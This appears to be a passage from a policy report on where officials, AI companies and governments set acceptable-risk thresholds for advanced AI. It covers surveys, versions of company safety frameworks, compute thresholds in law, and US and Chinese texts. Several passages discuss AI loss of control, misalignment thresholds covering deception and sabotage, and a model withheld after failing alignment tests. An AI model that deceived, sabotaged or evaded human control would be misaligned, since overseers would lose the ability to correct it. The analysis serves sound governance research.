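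The result also depends heavily on which disaster respondents have in mind. Ten million deaths is about 0.1% of the world's population. The catastrophe in LEAP's question would kill about 80 times as many people, so respondents would presumably tolerate less risk of it. Most definitions of catastrophe would also include a permanent loss of control, and 87% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The press release describes this scenario as one with no way to regain control, but the report does not. If respondents meant a permanent loss, far more than 61% of them expect a risk beyond their limit. If they were picturing a single agent that escapes for a week, the 33% median is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

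LEAP's wave 9 measured conditional risk in two scenarios and this survey measured tolerance, but neither measured both. If the same officials answered both sets of questions, an analyst could estimate where each draws the line. The tolerance question would need care, because it measures how much risk officials would accept for leadership in particular. If China caught up with the United States, an official might accept more risk to regain the lead without having become less cautious in general.

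Some respondents may not think in probabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to agree on which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. Their respondents found this easier. 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70% would bar AI from starting military actions that could lead to escalation between states, and 56% would ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation. These limits restrict what people let AI do, not how capable it may become, so someone could support all of them and still accept superintelligence as an adviser. A question about which systems to develop first is more closely related to capability. Only 10% would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, though declining to prioritise something is much weaker than refusing to build it.

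### What foreign policy experts expect from governments

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, ran a survey over almost the same weeks. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete, from members of CFR and of a network of similar institutes abroad. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no questions on the probability of catastrophe or on acceptable risk, so its results can't be used to determine where respondents place the danger line.

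The CFR survey suggests that these experts doubt governments will restrain AI together. On a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules, the median forecast for 2035 was 29. Respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules. An official who shares this pessimism may tolerate more risk, since she can't count on a rival to hold back. Officials may also have less influence than they do now. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 75% expect non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and that almost 70% expect AI laboratories to be the most powerful of these actors.

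CFR also asked respondents how various events would change their forecasts if they happened within three years. More than 70% said that a serious AI accident would push governance towards coherence. Five weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside companies. CFR could now survey the same people again and compare how they expected to react to an incident with how they did react, provided they consider this one serious enough.

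A second round would be harder to use as a measure of drift. CFR told respondents to treat frontier AI as "a moving target, not today's benchmark", so people answering in 2026 and in 2028 might imagine very different systems when asked about the frontier of 2035.

### Which surveys have a second round

Neither survey has been repeated, so each provides a starting point but no trend. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the national security survey's lead author, calls its findings a baseline. She expects that incidents disclosed after the survey closed would have influenced the answers, so it is a useful record of opinion just before those disclosures. Repeating the survey with new respondents would detect only large shifts. With 56 usable pairs of answers in each round, the 61% would have to change by about 18 points before an analyst could rule out chance, even if both samples were random. Surveying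 the same people again would reveal smaller changes.

The questions in surveys with several rounds are less relevant. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, has surveyed strategists and foresight specialists every year for four years. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% of the 447 respondents in the latest round expected AI to have a negative effect on global affairs over the next decade, up three points from a year earlier. If the two samples were of similar size, a three-point change is no larger than one standard error, so it could easily be noise. The share who saw job losses and disruption from technology such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity rose from 6% to 14%. That change is probably real, but it concerns the economy rather than catastrophe.

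At least one survey of officials has been repeated. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares waves from 2022 and 2023. A shift between the two waves may not last, and local governments have little say over whether a country builds superintelligence.

The surveys provide the least evidence about the groups that matter most to the theory of a race. Everyone in the national security survey was based in the United States, and only 3% of the CFR respondents who gave a location, about seven people, were in East Asia or the Pacific, so neither survey can provide the separate Chinese estimate that the two-state model requires. Legislators are also barely represented. About 16 people in the national security survey had worked in or for Congress, including staff.

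### Selection, sponsors and the effect of office

In their foreword to the national security survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for who agrees to take part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues more cautiously say that their sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. About 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample includes almost no ministers or generals who have never specialised in AI but would have a vote on whether to restrain it. The CFR survey reached a different group, but only 12% of those who named their sector (about 28 people) worked in national government, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

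The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and its representative called the national security results a "wake up call". A sponsor can influence which questions a survey asks and which results it advertises without affecting any answers. The headline figure of 61% may reflect such influence, since it counts ambiguous cases as alarm. But the published results also include much that doesn't help a campaign for restrictions, such as the 12% who would accept a 20% chance of catastrophe and the only 12% who would strongly prioritise safety over speed. Readers can check the main claim against the distribution of answers, which is the best protection against a sponsor's bias.

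Respondents' answers may depend on the office they hold, but the survey reports current and former officials together. Former officials can speak freely, but they no longer see the intelligence or carry the responsibility. Current officials may repeat their department's position, even in confidence. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and an official carrying it out may find it awkward to name a limit below 1%. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, where that pressure is probably greater.

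Turnover also means something different among officials than among researchers. If answers shift because a new administration has replaced its predecessor's appointees, a rival government would be right to treat the shift as real, because the new decision-makers draw the line in a different place. To separate the effects of holding office and turnover, a survey would have to follow the same people as they enter and leave government.

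## Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The national security survey measured how much risk officials would accept, but didn't tie that risk to a level of AI capability. By contrast, AI companies' safety frameworks list abilities that would make a model too dangerous without stronger protection, but rarely put a number on the risk. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

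METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies that have published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs first and have the longest records of changing them.

### How a framework states a line

Each line consists of a capability threshold, a test for it and a consequence. The first threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic and, in some cases, outside parties test models for such abilities. The consequence is a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters that block dangerous answers, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

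A model can cross a threshold without crossing the danger line if the company has good safeguards ready. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, that describe models "without additional" mitigations. The threshold is therefore where the inherent risk, before those mitigations, becomes unacceptable, while the danger line is where the residual risk, after them, does. The first version of Anthropic's policy connected the two. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

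### Coding a change

A coder can check whether a new version of a framework moved a line by inventing a fixed set of AI systems and working out what the old and new versions would require for each one. The line has risen if some systems that used to trigger a response no longer do. It has fallen if some systems trigger a response for the first time, so adding a threshold counts as lowering the line. A line splits when one threshold becomes several with different responses, and a company drops a line when it removes a threshold without a replacement that covers the same systems. If both versions treat every system the same way, the company has only reworded the line.

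Five elements of each framework need separate entries: the ability named, the baseline for comparison, the standard of proof, the required response, and any clause that allows weaker safeguards if a competitor goes ahead. They need separate entries because one can change without the others. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must protect against. The abilities that trigger ASL-3 stayed the same, so the threshold didn't move, but the required protection became weaker.

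Coders should also work without the company's summary of changes. Anthropic (2026) said on its website that neither update in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but the policy's change log describes "some substantive changes" in one of them.

| Version and date | Main changes | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 19, 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards lag | Starting point |
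| Anthropic 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Autonomous replication now prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards; AI research threshold added | Weaker response (replication); lowered (AI research) |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 31, 2025 | AI research threshold becomes two; threshold added for help to state weapons programmes | Split; lowered |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Weaker response |
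| Anthropic 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Entry-level AI research threshold removed; misalignment threshold added; company plans separated from advice to the industry | Dropped; lowered; weaker response |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Doubled rate of AI progress defined | Reworded, or raised on one reading |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 29, 2026 | More power for the company's oversight trust | No change to lines |
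| Anthropic 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Novel weapons threshold revised to fit the threat better | Reworded, by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing | Reworded, or raised on one reading |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Four risk levels; no release above "medium" | Starting point |
| OpenAI 2, April 15, 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical; persuasion removed; competitor clause | Reworded (levels); dropped (persuasion) |
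| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 17, 2024 | Thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | Starting point |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 4, 2025 | Deceptive alignment added | Lowered |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Definitions sharpened; harmful manipulation added | Reworded; lowered |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Tracked capability levels added in some domains; misalignment and AI research merged | Split; reworded |

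In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate framework to show how it complies with new laws, but it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's 2023 release rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while High in version 2 describes what the model can do. A very capable model with strong enough safeguards could therefore have been released under either version. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, but this doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI raised its line. The standard for the safeguards did become vaguer, because OpenAI no longer scored the remaining risk on a scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure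 it must be that the safeguards work.

### Baselines and standards of proof

A company can measure how much a model helps a weapon-maker by comparing it with no AI, older tools or a rival's latest model. If the baseline keeps moving, the accepted risk can rise in small steps, which Ziosi and colleagues compared to the boiling frog. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tied a weapons threshold to a date. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those dates. If both companies named the same ability, a model would therefore add more by OpenAI's measure, and OpenAI's threshold would be lower.

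The standard of proof a framework sets can matter as much as the ability it describes. Suppose the threshold is at 100 on some scale, and tests can be wrong by up to 20 points. A company that acts as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has reached 100 will act at a score of 80, while one that waits until it has shown this will act at 120. If better tests reduce the error to 5 points, the first company will act at 95 and the second at 105. Better tests therefore raise the line in practice for the first company and lower it for the second, although neither has changed its text or its view of the danger. Switching from "cannot rule out" to "shown" raises the line by 40 points with the poorer tests but by only 10 with the better ones.

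### Automated AI research, before and after

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to identify the most relevant risks from a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy.

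Version 3.4 replaces AI R&D-4 with two thresholds that have different triggers. A model meets the automated R&D threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also considers this threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Both conditions go far beyond entry-level research.

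The misalignment threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and deceiving people. It applies once such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Whether a system meets the threshold depends partly on how people use the system, and Anthropic's heading for the column is "Capability or usage threshold". The formula for the danger line includes only capability, so it would need another variable to represent such a threshold.

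The baseline changed from a junior employee to a whole research staff, or to the pace of progress without AI. The burden of proof also shifted. Starting with version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Now the automated R&D threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been, which is closer to "shown" than to "cannot rule out". The standard for misalignment is still strict, because plausibility is enough.

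The required response became weaker. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the more demanding recommendations "unilaterally".

A model that can do everything a junior researcher can, and that works throughout the company with wide access, would have crossed AI R&D-4. It could well meet the misalignment threshold now, but Anthropic would only have to report on the model's abilities, monitoring and risk. If the same model had few users and no access to anything sensitive, it would have crossed the old threshold but would meet neither of the new ones. A model that is a mediocre researcher but good at deception, and that has wide access, would meet only the misalignment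 threshold. The line therefore rose for capable models under tight restrictions and fell for deceptive models with wide access. A coder who recorded only that Anthropic had dropped AI R&D-4 would miss that the line fell for deceptive models.

Anthropic then revised the automated R&D threshold twice more. In version 3.0 it had written of compressing two years of past progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Anthropic's example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Twice that rate would mean an improvement of 81 times in a year. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms alone, they would improve ninefold while computing power still tripled:

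9 × 3 = 27 = 9^1.5

Progress would be only one and a half times as fast as usual. To reach 81 without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their usual pace.

Version 3.4 excluded another case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI restores it to ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but the field moves no faster than before. Anthropic explained that this would not count because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. Readers who had taken the earlier text more broadly would say that both revisions raised the line, but if Anthropic had always meant the narrower reading, the revisions changed only the wording.

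### When a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for the 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protection, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It described its previous policy as a commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did. That description makes the old policy sound stricter than it was, because a footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

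In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations. In one, it has a model that meets the automated R&D threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Such a race is probably the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

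Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's position is less definite. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Google DeepMind expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the whole industry adopts them.

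These clauses make one company's line depend on what other companies do. If a rival released a dangerous model, OpenAI could accept a higher risk without publishing a new framework or believing the technology had become safer. An analyst who looked only at the framework's text would miss this change in tolerance, or in the baseline.

### What companies did when models came close

A company's framework states its declared line, and what the company does when a model comes near that line shows its applied one. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI was similarly cautious. It treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with High capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as its first with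 High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026, without definitive evidence that either model had reached that level. The companies released all three models, so they responded to crossing or possibly crossing these thresholds by adding protections rather than withholding the models.

Some of the most restrictive decisions have had little to do with the declared thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos instead of releasing it to the general public, amid concern about its ability to find security flaws. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of its safety framework concerns cyberattacks. By mid-June Anthropic had released Mythos 5. This looks like a rapid rise in its applied line, but a company can release a model with better safeguards, or to selected users, without changing its view of what the model could do in the wrong hands.

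OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 also fell outside the main thresholds in its framework, which cover abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. A model can fail an alignment test without being more capable than one that passes, so the decision is evidence of what behaviour OpenAI will refuse to release but gives little indication of how much capability it will accept.

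Sometimes a company defines a threshold without settling what it will do when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. OpenAI defines Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. Its 2023 framework did not allow it to continue developing a model that was still at Critical after safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that, in version 2, OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. An analyst who coded only abilities would have found a clear line in version 2, but nobody outside the company could have deduced from it what OpenAI would do if a model reached that line.

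### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

The best-documented test of a declared line is that of Anthropic's automated R&D threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

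METR's two conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold can lie well below the danger line. Progress at 2.00 times the usual pace meets the condition and progress at 1.97 does not, but this difference should matter little, because the slower pace is hardly safer and estimates of acceleration are far too imprecise to distinguish the two.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The previous day, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the assessment was about a single model and the filing was about where research is heading.

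The distinction may affect Anthropic's obligations. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report that is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, and its commitments about competitors depend on the same term. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that this particular model crosses the automated R&D threshold. A company-wide finding based on expected progress therefore doesn't clearly trigger either obligation, although the competitor commitments also cover a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop.

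Anthropic's actions included three steps that version 3.4 does not prescribe. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Version 3.4 does call for measures such as stronger security research and better internal testing of safeguards, and Anthropic had completed part of this work before the declaration. On October 6, it finished a system for finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

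The delay does not imply a lower danger line, because Amodei wants to reach the same capabilities, only more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic apparently sees pace as a separate matter, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing another policy on it.

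### Slipping thresholds or better tests

Critics attribute the loosened text to companies setting thresholds while they are far away and relaxing them when a model reaches them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. The timing of Anthropic's changes supports this criticism. Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that the threshold was hard to rule out, and it narrowed ASL-3 security eight days before it first activated ASL-3. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. It had also failed to design tests in one domain around a required safety margin, and the new version dropped the fixed margin.

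Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It wrote that three-month deadlines forced its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It excluded sophisticated insiders because it thinks biological misuse is more likely to come from many people using a trick that gets past every filter on a public model than from theft. It had chosen autonomous replication as an early trigger in 2023 to have some threshold while it learned more, but by 2024 it believed that the abilities it had first described did not require ASL-3. This last change is unusually good evidence of a changed belief about risk, because Anthropic named the ability and explained that it now considered it less dangerous. The competition argument for version 3.0 is closer to a change in risk tolerance, because it justifies accepting more risk when a rival is careless, even though the rival's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's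 own models safer.

Timing alone can't settle the dispute, because companies examine a threshold most closely when a model is near it. Honest corrections and convenient ones should both cluster at that point. The direction of the changes is more informative. If companies were only correcting early guesses, they should find that some thresholds were too high, and they should sometimes tighten one just as it begins to restrict them. Most of the lowerings in the table are new thresholds, which are easy to add while no model is close.

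Comparing companies also helps explain why a framework changed. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion from its framework to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies had access to much the same published research, so OpenAI probably did not make the change because the evidence had shown persuasion to be harmless. The companies probably disagreed about which risks belong in such a framework.

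Independent reviewers have found improvements along with the loosening. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the latest version better overall, mainly because of its new tracked levels and a higher security standard. But it finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind's assessments have included explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). If the company published those decisions with the probabilities behind them, outsiders could see directly how much risk it tolerates.

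Even a reviewer with inside access may be unable to share what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic had based its November declaration on expectations of that kind.

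That declaration is the strongest evidence against the critics. Anthropic could have waited for a model that clearly met the threshold, and most of the researchers closest to the data had leaned towards "not yet" for the July models. Instead it used a forecast as its basis for announcing that it had met the threshold. A critic can reply that the announcement required little sacrifice, because the 2026 rewrite had already removed the commitment to stop. The six-week delay weakens that reply, since Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race, but the delay was Anthropic's own choice and it can decide differently for the next model.

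## Danger lines in government documents

Companies can loosen their own safety frameworks whenever they like, but not laws, so official documents give separate evidence of where governments draw the line. A few contain compute thresholds, which analysts can compare directly from year to year. Most only describe catastrophe or loss of control in words, which take some care to turn into a measurement.

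### Four compute thresholds

In October 2023, President Joe Biden required companies to tell the US government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. His *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous in biology.

The European Union set its line at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training computation. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces that part of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", and the model then counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model in this class because of what it can do, however little computation its training took.

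California returned to the American figure of 10²⁶, and its law counts the compute used in any later fine-tuning towards the total. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the law as *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate also adopted 10²⁶ for the state's RAISE Act, which has a definition of a frontier model that closely follows California's.

| Text | Threshold (operations in training) | What crossing it triggers |
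|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 30, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports to the government on training, security and test results |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California SB 53, September 29, 2025 | 10²⁶, including fine-tuning | Public reports on new models; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
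| New York RAISE Act, December 19, 2025 (amended March 2026, in force from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Published safety protocols from large developers |

A developer can cross any of these thresholds and continue its work, provided it meets the extra duties. The thresholds mark where a government wants to look more closely, which may be well below the level of risk it would consider unacceptable.

Biden told the Commerce Secretary to replace his provisional number with a technical definition and keep that definition up to date. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computation models use, names xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the month after Trump rescinded the order. No released model was therefore known to have crossed the American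 threshold during its fifteen months in force, although companies also had to report models they were still planning. Epoch AI has already identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold of 10²⁵.

### How an unchanged number moves

Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An unchanged threshold thus covers more models every year, including many far behind the best. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a threshold that starts at the level of the largest run will be one sixty-fourth of that level three years later. An analyst who counted regulated models would conclude that governments had become stricter, even though the threshold had not changed.

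An analyst who looked at the models that escape regulation would conclude the opposite. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Call the factor *g*. After *n* years, a model trained with *C* operations can do what would once have taken

*C* × *g*ⁿ

operations. With *C* at 10²⁶ and *n* at 3, that is 2.7 × 10²⁷ on the lowest estimate and about 2 × 10³¹ on the highest. To go on exempting only the capabilities it exempted at first, a government would have to cut the threshold to about 4 × 10²⁴ or 5 × 10²⁰. If it leaves the number alone, its legal line rises, and no official need have changed their mind about anything.

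The range is too wide for an analyst to correct a threshold with much confidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which places models on a single capability scale, identifies later models that match an earlier one with less computation, and fits a trend when there are at least three such models. The paper also estimates that the capability achievable with a fixed amount of training computation rises by about 0.4 units a year. At that rate, a threshold left unchanged for three years would exempt models about 1.2 units more capable than those it exempted at first.

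But one yearly rate may not suit every threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency had improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the frontier, but by much less for those training small models. Biden's general threshold may therefore have loosened faster than his biological one.

Training computation also leaves out some of what makes a model capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that a finished model can perform much better if it spends more computation on each answer, which none of the four thresholds counts. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one and comes close to matching it with a fraction of the computation. California's decision to include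 fine-tuning closes a smaller gap. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, so including it affects whether a model crosses the threshold only if the model was already within about 1% of it.

Officials can revise the numbers, but a revision would be hard to interpret too. The European Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the number, because training a dangerous model then takes less computation, but a more advanced state of the art is a reason to raise it, so that the rules cover only the leading models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it fits models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher number. It must also consider how simple the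 definition is and whether outsiders can check it. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷, legislators might just have wanted to spare smaller companies. They knew that this could leave dangerous models uncovered, since they wrote into the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation.

So far legislators have amended the rules around the compute thresholds but have not changed the thresholds' values. The EU amended the AI Act on July 8, 2026 through the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the version of July 27 still has the 10²⁵ threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced its compute test for a large developer with a revenue test, which brought it closer to California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces that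 amendment to negotiations between the governor and lawmakers after the bill had passed. A company with a dangerous model and modest revenue now has fewer duties in New York than it might have had under the compute test, but the change is very little evidence of how dangerous state officials think AI is.

### American warnings, 2023 to 2026

Biden's order defined models of concern by their capabilities and used computation only as a stand-in. The definition gives three examples of serious risk: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition applies even to models with safeguards, so it concerns inherent risk. Biden also wanted to see companies' test results on whether models could replicate themselves.

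The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 warned that the most powerful systems may pose "novel national security risks in the near future", and gave cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples. It did not list loss of control among them, although elsewhere it called for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

The next major text, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), was narrower again. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a "covered frontier model" based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

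The number of dangers named in these three texts falls from three to two to one. This doesn't show that the US government had stopped worrying about loss of control, because the texts had different purposes. Biden's order was meant to cover all of AI policy, from civil rights to the labour market. The 2026 order is mostly about defending computer networks, and an official who feared loss of control would have had little reason to bring it up there.

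California and New York wrote loss of control into law. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the New York State Senate used the same words. Both laws list this as one way a disaster could happen. In California's law, the disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The survey of national security specialists asked about more than 10 million deaths, so thresholds for "catastrophic" can differ by a factor of 200,000.

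### China's framework and the Qiushi essay

China offers a cleaner comparison because a national standards committee has published two versions of the same document. The first *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". This warning appeared under ethics, near the end of the list of risks.

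The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles and described the danger as a threat to humanity's survival. It also proposed grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The committee, title and purpose were the same as a year earlier, so the greater prominence of loss of control is unlikely to come from comparing different kinds of document.

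In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

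An essay in a party journal isn't a policy, and only two months earlier Beijing had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. But an official can believe the danger is real and still suspect the motives of an American company that urges everyone to slow down. Together, the three Chinese texts suggest that concern about loss of control has become more respectable, and perhaps more common, among Chinese officials. None of them gives a probability or names a capability that nobody should build, so the two-state model of a race still lacks the Chinese estimate it requires.

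### Britain and the summits

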